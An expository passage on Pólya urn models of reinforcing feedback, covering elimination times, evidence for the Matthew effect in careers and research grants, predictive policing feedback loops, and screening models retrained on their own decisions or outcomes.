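A quantity used in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* gives the average time to elimination in a few lines. Let

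*S* = −*n*[*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)].

This entropy is largest at an equal split and is zero when one group is gone. In one round the share changes by zero on average, with a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*n*. For small random changes of this kind, the average change in *S* is half its second derivative times the variance:

½ · (−*n*/(*x*(1 − *x*))) · (*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*) = −½.

So *S* falls by one half per round on average, whatever the current share. If the split is even at first, *S* starts at *n* ln 2 and takes an average of 2*n* ln 2 rounds, or about 1.39*n*, to reach zero. *The iPod Model* (2014) derives the same expression by solving a differential equation.

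| Admissions per round | Mean rounds until one group is gone | Typical departure from 50% after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 69 | 21 points |
| 5,000 | about 6,900 | 2 points |

The last column gives standard deviations, which follow from the same variance. With one round a year, a small graduate programme could lose a group by chance within a few generations of staff, but at a large university the process is too slow to matter on any human timescale. Individual runs vary widely around the mean. With 50 admissions per round, about 7% of runs still have both groups after 150 rounds.

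Because the drift is zero, each group's chance of surviving equals its current share, so the smaller group is more likely to disappear. If B starts with 20% of the admissions, one group disappears after about *n* rounds on average, and there is an 80% chance that it is B.

The mean time to lose a group depends on the length of the window as well as the number of people in it. If each year's admissions follow the shares over the last four years, a similar calculation multiplies that time by the square of the records' average age. Records aged one to four years are 2.5 years old on average, so the time is 6.25 times as long. A college with 50 admissions a year would then take about 430 years to lose a group, compared with 69 years when it uses only the latest year. The time also depends on how much of the stock changes at once. In *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024), elimination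 takes more generations when a larger fraction of the population is replaced at each step.

A group can be eliminated only if the college forgets everything, including its starting balls. In *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020), each added ball leaves the urn after a fixed number of steps, but the starting balls never leave, so neither group's chance of the next place can reach zero. *Pólya urn with memory kernel and asymptotic behaviours of autocorrelation function* (2021) approximates the long-run distribution of the share by ignoring the order in which balls leave. When added balls stay for many steps, this distribution is close to the Beta distribution of the standard urn. With five permanent balls of each colour, the standard deviation is again 15 points, but it now measures how the share varies over time at a single college,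 whereas in the standard urn it measured how final shares vary between colleges. The constants α and β in GRADE's university formula would act as permanent balls if the department kept only recent seasons.

In simulations for *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026), urns with finite memory, which forget old draws, gave results close to those with unlimited memory when each new draw added little to the urn.

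Filling a few places from outside also prevents either group from being permanently eliminated. Suppose a fair coin decides the group for *k* of the *n* places each round. When *k* is a small part of *n*, each group's share varies over time with a distribution close to Beta(*k*, *k*), regardless of *n*. With one such place per round, the share spends equal time at every level, including long periods near 0 and 100%. With five, it usually stays between 35% and 65%.

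The size of the college still determines how long a gap lasts. With five coin-toss places per round, a gap takes on average about 7 rounds to halve if there are 50 admissions and about 690 if there are 5,000.

### Limits and kinds of permanence

The table lists the long-run result of each rule. Changing *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, or adding one extra ball per draw, is enough to move an urn from one row to another, so we cannot predict the kind of gap just from knowing that past selections raise the chance of future ones. The long-run results also don't show how long an urn takes to approach them. An urn very close to the standard one may behave like the one in the first row for centuries.

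| Variant | Long-run share of group A | Kind of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard urn | random, from a Beta distribution | frozen random share |
| Power urn, γ above 1 | 0 or 100% | exclusion of a group picked by chance |
| Power urn, γ below 1 | 50% | none; gaps fade |
| Majority of three | 0 or 100% | exclusion of a group picked by chance |
| Majority of three, followed 90% of the time | 15% or 85% | stable unequal level; chance picks the leader |
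| Friedman's urn | 50% | none; gaps fade |
| Standard urn with some places in a fixed outside mix | the outside mix | stable level, unequal if the mix is |
| Unequal rewards | 100% for the better-rewarded group | near-exclusion of the other group |
| Unequal rewards with even outside additions | between 50% and 100% for the better-rewarded group | stable unequal level |
| Only the latest admissions count | 0 or 100% | exclusion of a group picked by chance |
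| Only the latest admissions count, plus permanent balls or coin-toss places | no limit; the share keeps moving | gaps fade and recur |

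## Evidence for the Matthew effect in people's careers

Urn models show how early luck could turn into a lasting lead. Sociologists first looked for this effect in the careers of scientists. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. Much of his evidence came from his colleague Harriet Zuckerman, whose *Scientific Elite* drew on interviews with 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, acknowledged that he had used so much of her material that she should have been a co-author of the 1968 paper.

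### Credit for the same work

The laureates told Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton found this pattern in papers written by a famous and an unknown scientist together, where readers remember the famous name, and in independent discoveries of the same thing, where the more famous scientist usually gets most of the credit. The quality of the work is about equal in both situations, so it can't explain the difference in credit. Merton trusted the laureates because they were describing an unfair benefit to themselves, but their accounts were recollections.

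Merton later quoted the case of the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who wrote two papers together and were each senior author of one. The paper led by Lewontin, who was better known in the field, collected about 525 citations, and Hubby's collected about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. However, Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of using it, so readers may have had other reasons to cite Lewontin's more.

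Cumulative advantage is the larger claim that recognition brings jobs, equipment and able colleagues, which then help a scientist earn more recognition. Merton did not expect the resulting gaps to widen forever. He asked why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller universities had only about a third of American laureates instead of nearly all of them. He suggested that ambitious young scientists may avoid departments crowded with eminent ones, and that poorer universities may compete by concentrating their money in a few fields.

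### Why unequal careers are not enough

Scientific output is very uneven, and the most productive researchers tend to remain so. Nature (2026) reported that the top 10% of Polish researchers produced 45% of the country's publications, and that members of this group generally remained productive. The Matthew effect would produce this pattern, but so would lasting differences in ability or effort.

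Suppose the same 100 people apply for a grant in every round. Half are strong applicants with an 80% chance of winning each time, and half are weak applicants with a 20% chance. Winning has no effect on later chances. On average, 40 of the 50 first-round winners are strong applicants, so 68% of the winners win again in the second round, compared with 32% of the first-round losers. The gap in total wins also keeps growing, and after ten rounds a typical strong applicant has eight grants while a typical weak one has two.

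To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where early success is unrelated to ability. They have either assigned success at random or compared narrow winners with narrow losers.

### Early success handed out at random

The cleanest evidence that early luck changes final outcomes comes from an experiment on song downloads. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and each person also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

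Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's share of downloads varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The worlds resemble repeated runs of the same urn, except that quality limited the role of luck. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 participants from a quite different population.

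The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors ran field experiments on four websites, giving an early success to randomly chosen projects or people. Healy (2014) quotes their results at length in *success breeds success up to a point*. The researchers considered all the Epinions reviews in the table very helpful, and the Wikipedia editors were all among the most productive 1%.

| Website | Sample | Early success given at random | Later success without it | Later success with it |
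|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding) | 200 projects | a donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (reviews) | 305 reviews | a "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors | an award | fewer awards | more awards |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The petition result was not statistically significant. In an earlier Wikipedia experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*) found that an award also raised editors' productivity by 60%. The editors may therefore have earned part of their later success, even though they received the first award by luck.

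### Where the effect weakens or reverses

In a second Kickstarter test that Healy quotes, one donation from the researchers helped projects attract other donors, and three more added much less, if anything. Of the projects that received no donation from the researchers, 32% attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those that received one and 87% of those that received four. The difference between 74% and 87% could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show whether the three extra donations had any effect.

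Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tried to settle the petition result in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* by posting 400 similar petitions and giving each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. After excluding people who signed several of the petitions, they found that those starting with 5 signatures gained 0.47 on average, while those starting with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 starting signatures to produce one extra.

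These figures also show how a Matthew effect can fail to preserve a lead. In a pair of petitions, one from the top group and one from the bottom, the top petition starts with 92% of their combined signatures but receives only 63% of the new ones. Its share therefore falls even though it attracts more new support, as in an urn where gaps fade. The experiment measured only the influence of seeing other people's signatures. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that popular petitions also reach more people, which could make the total feedback much stronger.

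Bad luck may be easier to undo than good luck. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave more than 100,000 website comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An initial upvote led to more upvotes. An initial downvote led to more votes of both kinds, and the net score of these comments was ultimately no worse than that of comments given no initial vote.

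Better options can also recover. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), participants saw an inverted popularity ranking of songs, and the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains that some people ignore popularity and choose the better option, which makes the next people slightly more likely to choose it, until it may take the lead. This only works if some people try the less popular option. A listener can easily try an unpopular song, but a college never sees how an applicant it rejected would have done there.

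Long-run career data also show many early leaders falling behind. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found that exceptional young performers typically made fast early progress, while world-class adults had progressed gradually. Beautiful Minds' *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness* quotes a finding that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. That number exaggerates the turnover, because even if every child in the top 1% became a top earner, they would make up only a fifth of the top 5%. Both findings are evidence against the idea that an early lead usually lasts, though neither isolates the effect of early luck.

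### Narrow winners and losers of research grants

A cutoff can separate people of nearly equal merit. Merton said that the best of those left out occupy the "41st chair", a reference to the French Academy, which had 40 seats and never admitted Descartes or Molière. Merton blamed such exclusions more on the fixed number of places than on poor judgment.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied Dutch scientists who applied for a €250,000 grant soon after their PhDs. The funder ranked the proposals by score and funded those above a threshold. The two lowest-scoring winners and the two highest-scoring losers in a competition had almost the same scores, so which of them won was close to random. The paper compared applicants just above the threshold with those just below it, a method called a regression discontinuity design.

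| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight. Their publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff, so Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led to better research, though it may have given winners time to write better proposals.

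Much of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Dividing wins by applications gives a success rate of 25% for losers who applied again and 44% for winners who did. If losers had applied as often as winners but kept their 25% success rate, 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would have closed about 30% of the gap. Raising their success rate to 44% first would have left about half the gap, and applying as often as winners would then have closed the rest. Lower participation therefore accounts for between 30% and 52% of the gap, depending on the order of the calculation. Even this range is rough, because the losers who kept applying may have been unusually strong.

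*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), a much larger replication, found a smaller effect in 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later won another grant. Among those close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflected differences between applicants that existed before the first decision.

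Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimated each applicant's quality. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a loss. An earlier win did not improve later review scores. This suggests the Matthew effect works mainly through applicants' decisions to apply again, and less through reviewers' judgments than the Dutch data implied. However, Traag and colleagues' data covered only repeat applications to the same funder, so they could not distinguish people who applied elsewhere from people who stopped applying.

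The same gap in the data can make failure look helpful. *Early-career failure can lead to future success, according to US study* (Physics World, 2019) reported that scientists who narrowly missed an early grant later did better than narrow winners. Traag and colleagues found this pattern among people who reapplied, but it disappeared when they compared citations for all applicants near the cutoff, probably because losers tended to reapply only if their work was doing well.

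### From lucky people to unequal groups

All these studies follow the later success of the same person, song or project that got the early boost. Lucky early boosts widen inequality within every group but mostly average out between groups. If two groups each had 100 applicants near the Dutch cutoff, all with an even chance of winning, luck would typically leave the groups' early success rates about 7 percentage points apart. If an early win adds 16 points to the chance of a later one, as in the Dutch data, the later gap would be only about 1 point, or about 0.1 point with 10,000 applicants in each group.

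A lasting group gap arises more easily when members of a group share the same luck. If a panel happens to favour one group for a year and raises its early success rate by 20 points, the later gap is about 3 points however large the groups are. Stehlík (2026), in *Luck, cutoffs, and the stories we tell about success*, gives the example of school-entry dates. Children born just after the entry date share the luck of being up to a year older than their classmates, and teachers may mistake their maturity for ability.

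Groups can also differ in how well their members recover from the same bad luck. Merton argued that schools reward early promise, and that late developers from poor families are more likely to drop out than those from wealthy families, who can stay in education until their talent shows. Suppose half of each group wins an early grant, and 50% of the losing applicants in group A apply again, compared with 30% in group B. With the Dutch success rates, 19% of group A and 17% of group B would eventually win a mid-career grant. This gap would remain in groups of any size, even though both groups had equal luck.

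Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich distinguished two meanings of cumulative advantage in their 2006 review, *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*. In the strict sense, a person's present success affects how much they gain next. In the other sense, belonging to a group affects a person's gains at every stage, so a group gap can widen even if past success has no effect of its own. The experiments and grant studies test the strict sense. Merton's example of late developers involves both, because an early setback does more harm in one social class than in another.

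One person's luck can also help other members of their group. When we use the Pólya urn for groups, we assume that admitting one person from group A raises the chances of the next applicant from A. None of the experiments or grant studies tested this assumption. A screening model can create the link through features that members of a group share. GRADE's university feature did this for people from the same university, since each admission raised the score of later applicants from there. If two groups have the same mix of universities and of every other feature the model uses, the model has no way to favour one of them.

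## Predictive policing modelled as an urn

A Pólya urn can model two groups only if one member's success raises the chances of that group's next member. Predictive policing has this link by design. The software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. When an officer records a crime on a street, another patrol therefore becomes more likely for everyone who lives there. Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop as an urn, and their paper is the best-known use of urns for a system trained on its own results.

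### The Oakland simulation

They built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), a study of drug policing in Oakland, California. Drug use is a useful test because it can be estimated from a national health survey, without police data. Lum and Isaac applied the survey to a synthetic population of the city and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly. In the police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

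They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. The simulated patrols did not change the records, so the algorithm only reproduced a gap that was already in them, and this is not yet evidence of feedback.

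To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed these extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted places. The 20% was an assumption, and it limits the feedback, since the crime count for a place that police target every day can't exceed 1.2 times its original value.

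Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. If patrols find extra crime, even records that start out representative become unrepresentative.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two districts. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district, and each day has three steps:

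1. Draw a ball at random and note its district.
2. Send the officer there. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

A district's share of the balls is both the police's estimate of its share of crime and its chance of the next patrol.

If the crime rates are equal, this is the standard urn, except that nothing changes on days when a visit finds no crime. The final share again follows the Beta distribution set by the starting records, and the crime rate affects only how many days the urn takes to settle.

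Now suppose the rates are 10% and 11%. A hundred visits add ten balls on average in the first district and eleven in the second, so this is an urn with unequal rewards. By Renlund's lemma, the second district's share of the balls goes to 100% whatever the starting records, even though its share of actual crime is only 52.4%.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the patrols are for. May and Flournoy (2009) study the same kind of urn as a way to run clinical trials in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*. The colours represent two treatments, and a good response adds balls. Nearly all patients eventually get the better treatment, which is the purpose of the design. An officer who wanted only to find as many crimes as possible would also go to the 11% district every day. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to follow the distribution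 of crime, and by that standard the urn fails badly, since the first district has almost half the crime and ends up with almost none of the patrols.

### Residents' reports and a correction

Police also learn about crimes from residents. Ensign and colleagues assume that these reports arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer goes, so they act as balls added to the urn from outside the loop. The reports reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If they arrive at the same rates as the officer's discoveries and count equally, the second district's share settles at 53.6% instead of 100%. If a discovered crime counts ten times as much as a reported one, the share settles at 63%.

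Reports also make the urn settle quickly. With equal weights, its distance from the final level halves each time the number of records grows about threefold. But the urn can only be as accurate as the reports. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation for Bogotá that used only victims' reports. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they actually had.

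The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the discovered crimes before they reach the software. The more often police visit a district, the more of its discoveries they throw away. If a district's share of patrols is *x*, each crime found there is discarded with probability *x* and kept with probability 1 − *x*. With crime rates λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub>, the expected number of balls added per day is then

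*x* · λ<sub>A</sub> · (1 − *x*) for district A, and (1 − *x*) · λ<sub>B</sub> · *x* for district B.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ<sub>A</sub> to λ<sub>B</sub> regardless of A's current share. A's share therefore converges to λ<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>).

This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its chance of entering the data. A crime found in a district that gets 80% of patrols would count 1.25 times, and one found in the other district five times. Keeping 20% of the crimes found in the first district and 80% of those found in the second gives the same one-to-four weighting. Police can do this without access to the software's code, since only its input changes.

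Ensign and colleagues tested the urn on Oakland. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents (609), which they call Top1, with the runner-up (379) and with a district picked at random (7). The correct shares are calculated from estimates of actual drug use. The limits with reports are calculated by giving reports and discoveries equal weight.

| | Top1 and runner-up | Top1 and random district |
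|---|---|---|
| Top1's share of records at the start | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Limit with discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Limit with reports as well | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Limit with the correction | 56.7% | 61.0% |

In the comparison with the random district, reports alone eventually remove 33 of the 38 percentage points of error in the starting records. The correction removes all 38 but discards a lot of data. The urn must keep 616 new incidents to bring Top1's share down to 80%, about halfway to the correct value. At first it discards nearly every incident found in Top1, so the police would have to discover roughly 4,600 incidents for the urn to keep 616.

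### How long the runaway takes

Renlund's lemma gives the limit of 100% but not the time needed to approach it. A technique that Janson (2024) uses in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* makes the speed easy to calculate. Each ball has its own alarm clock, which rings at random times, once per unit of time on average. When a clock rings, the officer visits that ball's district. Each clock is equally likely to ring next, so the sequence of visits has the same probabilities as in the urn, but the two colours grow independently. After time *s*, the first district's records have grown by a factor of about e<sup>0.10*s*</sup> and the second's by about e<sup>0.11*s*</sup>.

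The ratio of the second district's records to the first's grows as e<sup>0.01*s*</sup>. Moving from an even split to 90:10 requires a ratio of 9, which takes *s* = ln 9/0.01, or about 220. By then the second district's records have grown by a factor of 9<sup>11</sup>, about 31 billion, and the first district's by 9<sup>10</sup>, about 3.5 billion. The combined total has grown by a factor of about 17 billion, so a police department that started with 50 records from each district would need about 1.7 trillion records to reach 90:10.

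The table also gives the growth in total records needed to reach smaller gaps, ignoring chance. The last column uses 1.31, the ratio of drug use between Top1 and the runner-up.

| Split reached from an even start | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates in the ratio 1 to 1.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 60:40 | 72-fold | 5-fold |
| 75:25 | 118,000-fold | 70-fold |
| 90:10 | 17-billion-fold | 6,100-fold |

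Even with the larger difference in rates, and with Top1 starting at its actual 61.6%, the urn has to grow from 988 records to about a million before Top1 reaches 90%.

The first district's share of the patrols also falls slowly once it is small. May and Flournoy prove that the worse option's share shrinks in proportion to the number of draws raised to a negative exponent, which is −1/11 here. Halving the district's share therefore requires the total number of visits to grow about 2,000-fold.

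So the result for rates of 10% and 11% is correct, but no police department that keeps all its records would ever see it. Even in a small urn that starts with five records from each district, by the time the difference in rates has moved the expected split to about 60:40, chance has already spread the outcomes of different runs by about 15 percentage points.

Dropping old records makes the runaway much faster, because new records replace old ones instead of adding to a growing total. The PredPol algorithm that Lum and Isaac ran uses a sliding window of past crimes. If each forecast uses only the crimes found in the latest round, the ratio between the districts' records grows by 10% per round and reaches 9 after 23 rounds. Reaching 9 takes about 58 rounds with a four-round window, and about 11 or 12 years with a one-year window that moves forward daily. At the Oakland ratio, it would take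 about four years with the one-year window.

A short memory also makes chance matter more. The 10% district can take over if it does well by luck for a few rounds. By the standard approximation from population genetics, it takes over in about 1% of runs with 50 records per round and about 28% of runs with ten.

All these figures assume that police choose a district at random, with probability proportional to its records. PredPol instead flags the areas with the highest predicted rates. If police always go to the district with more records, any initial lead gives that district every patrol from the first day. Unless crimes in the other district are reported to police, it never gets another record, even if it has more crime. The rule for turning forecasts into patrols therefore affects how fast a gap grows at least as much as the difference in crime rates does.

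### Repeated assessments of one person

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, uses the urn to model a single defendant whom courts assess several times. A high-risk classification can lead to detention or closer supervision, after which the defendant may lose a job and score higher at the next assessment. The urn starts with one ball for high risk and one for low risk, and each classification adds *k* more balls of the same kind.

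Defendants who start out identical can end up with very different chances of being classified as high-risk. With *k* = 0.1, a person's long-run chance follows Beta(10, 10), so most people stay near 50%. With *k* = 10, it follows Beta(0.1, 0.1), and most people end close to 0 or 100%. Laufer notes that these results are purely theoretical.

The paper also states that a tiny bias between groups can grow into a visible one over repeated decisions. Its simulations don't show this, since they follow only identical defendants. The standard urn doesn't imply it either, because its drift is zero and individual luck mostly averages out within a group. With *k* = 10 and 1,000 people in a group, the group's average typically ends within a point or two of where it began. The gap would grow only if the bias were added again at every assessment. With *k* = 1, a one-point bias at each of 15 assessments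 would raise the group's average by about two points.

### Three algorithms in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using real crime records and three forecasting methods. One was PredPol, which gives recent crimes more weight. The other two represented traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crime was densest. One of these used a month of records and the other used at least a year. The researchers ran each method in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

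| | PredPol | Density map, one month | Density map, a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in which patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The method with a long memory and no extra weight on recent crime also changed most slowly in six of the eight settings. This fits the calculation above, in which old records slow change. PredPol had access to just as much history but gave more weight to recent crime. PredPol's patrols were still the most evenly spread on average over the 300 days, so the ranking of the three methods depends on when they are compared.

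The direction of the racial gap depended on the crime data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Some gaps narrowed for a time because patrols were moving towards neighbourhoods that police had not favoured at the start. Semsar and colleagues contrast this with the steady runaway in Ensign and colleagues' urn.

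Part of the difference may come from how officers find crime. In the urn, twice as many visits bring twice as many discoveries. In the Baltimore simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so one officer detects 50% of crimes, two detect 75% and four detect 94%. Quadrupling the officers therefore less than doubles the number of recorded crimes, which weakens the feedback among neighbourhoods that have patrols. A neighbourhood with no officers and no reports still adds no records to the data.

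The simulation treats recorded crimes as all crimes and assumes that patrols don't deter anyone. There is little field evidence on the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when PredPol's type of algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine what happens when a model trains on data from its own patrols for a long time.

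### From police records to admissions

Police and colleges both get data only from the places or people they select. A police database counts the crimes officers found, and this count rises with the number of visits. But a screening model trained on outcome labels usually estimates a success rate per person admitted, which doesn't rise just because the college admits more people.

Suppose a college has admitted 100 people from group A and 10 from group B, and 80% of each group graduated. If a model allocated places by number of graduates, as predictive policing allocates patrols by number of crimes, it would give A 91% of the next places, because A has 80 of the 88 graduates. A model that estimates success rates would instead find 80% for both groups. Its estimate for B is less precise, with a standard error of 13 percentage points against 4 for A, but B's smaller number of admissions doesn't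 bias the estimate downwards.

The data from a runaway urn are enough to correct it. May and Flournoy prove that the estimated average response to each treatment converges to the true one, even though the worse treatment's share of patients goes to zero, because the number of patients who get it still grows without limit. In the same way, a police department that divided the crimes found in each district by the visits made there would eventually learn that the rates are 10% and 11%. This works only if visits to the first district never stop, but a college with a cutoff may stop admitting a group altogether.

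Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, make a similar distinction between patrols and parole. A patrol produces a count of the crimes it caught, while a parole board has selective labels, because it sees how people behave only if it releases them. Ensign and colleagues compare this to tasting apples, where you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. A college that trains on outcomes has the same problem as the parole board, because it sees outcomes only for the students it admits.

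If the college uses hybrid labels, which record an unseen outcome as a failure, the measured success rates again depend on how many people it admits from each group. If 200 people from each group applied in the example above, the measured rates are 40% for A and 4% for B, because the college admitted ten times as many people from A. Each extra admission from A raises A's rate, just as each extra patrol raises a district's crime count. The policing urn therefore describes this college much better than it describes one that trains only on the outcomes of the people it admitted. Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability could also correct the hybrid labels, but only for applicants who had some chance of admission, and many have no chance under a strict cutoff.

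## What a screening model learns from its own admissions

A college that uses its own decisions as labels trains each new model to predict the previous model's decisions. Whether a chance gap between two groups then persists or widens depends on how the college turns a predicted probability into a decision.

### Decision labels

Suppose the model uses only an applicant's group and estimates the chance of admission as the fraction of that group's past applicants who got in. If that fraction is 52% for group A, the college could admit each new applicant from A with a 52% chance. On average, the new files then contain the same fraction of admissions as the old ones, so the drift is zero. Each group is then a separate standard Pólya urn, with admission and rejection as the two colours.

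A larger archive again reduces the effect of luck. If each group starts with 50 admissions and 50 rejections on file, and the college refits after every decision, the gap between the groups' long-run selection rates has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

The college could instead admit everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If the past admission rates are 52% for A and 48% for B, it admits everyone from A and nobody from B. Suppose each group has 1,000 past files and 250 new applicants a year. The gap between the recorded admission rates grows from 4 points to 23 after one year and 52 after four, even though the applicants haven't changed.

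A real model uses much more information than an applicant's group, so retraining it on decisions made with a threshold can leave it unchanged. If a college admits everyone with a grade average above 7 and rejects everyone else, the new labels follow that rule exactly, and a model fitted to them reproduces it. Most of the harm occurs at the first step, when the threshold replaces mixed human decisions about similar applicants with uniform ones. Later refitting changes little, and the gap stays near its new size.

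*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference between the two decision rules with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes doctors from nurses, and the training data contain two nurses for every doctor. The most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse, so retraining on its labels makes doctors rarer in the data. A classifier that picks labels at random, in proportion to their frequency, keeps the ratio at two to one.

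They also derived a limit on how far such a loop can go. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*, and all of them join the training data. The training method is calibrated to within δ if the bias in the model's labels differs from the bias in its training data by at most δ. Suppose the model always adds the full δ, and let *d* be the extra bias that has built up in the data. The data stop changing when a new batch has the same extra bias as the old data:

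*k*(*d* + δ)/(*m* + *k*) = *d*, so *d* = *k*δ/*m*.

The model's own extra bias is then *d* + δ, which equals

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

If the model supplies 80% of new labels and δ is one percentage point, the total cannot exceed 5 points. If people supply no new labels, *m* is zero and the total has no limit.

In one experiment, about 70% of the training labels for certain kinds of photograph were female. The first model labelled about 90% of these photographs as female, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels. So about 20 of the 27 points came from the initial training, before any feedback. In another experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs grew by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. That model also picked the most likely label each time, but its errors on uncertain images roughly matched the mix in its training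 data.

The difference between the decision rules was clearer in text generators. When a model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

More recently, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also found that repeatedly training language models on their own text mostly left their traits unchanged or weakened them. When a trait did grow, changing only the random seed usually removed the growth. The paper warns that amplification can easily occur if a provider keeps updating a model on user feedback that rewards the trait. A college would face a similar risk if its staff consistently favoured one group when correcting the model.

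### Outcome labels and performative prediction

Outcomes provide information that an urn doesn't contain, but a model can still affect those outcomes, for example when a college gives scholarships to the students the model scored highest.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of models that change the data later used to train and judge them. They call the retraining loop repeated risk minimisation. The college deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model with the smallest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on those data, and deploys that one. A model is performatively stable, or a fixed point of the loop, if refitting returns the same model.

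They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1,

where

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit,
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit,
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum, so a large γ keeps the best model from moving far when the data shift.

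Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. If it is 0.9, cutting the distance to a tenth can take 22 refits. Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples in which retraining never converges because the ratio is 1 or more, or because the loss doesn't curve enough.

One of their examples, about a biased coin, also works for two groups. Let *X* be +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let the model predict a success rate of ½ + θ*X*. The true rate is

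½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*,

where 2μ is the gap that would exist without the model and ε measures how strongly predictions affect success. With squared error as the loss, each refit gives

θ<sub>next</sub> = μ + εθ,

which converges to μ/(1 − ε).

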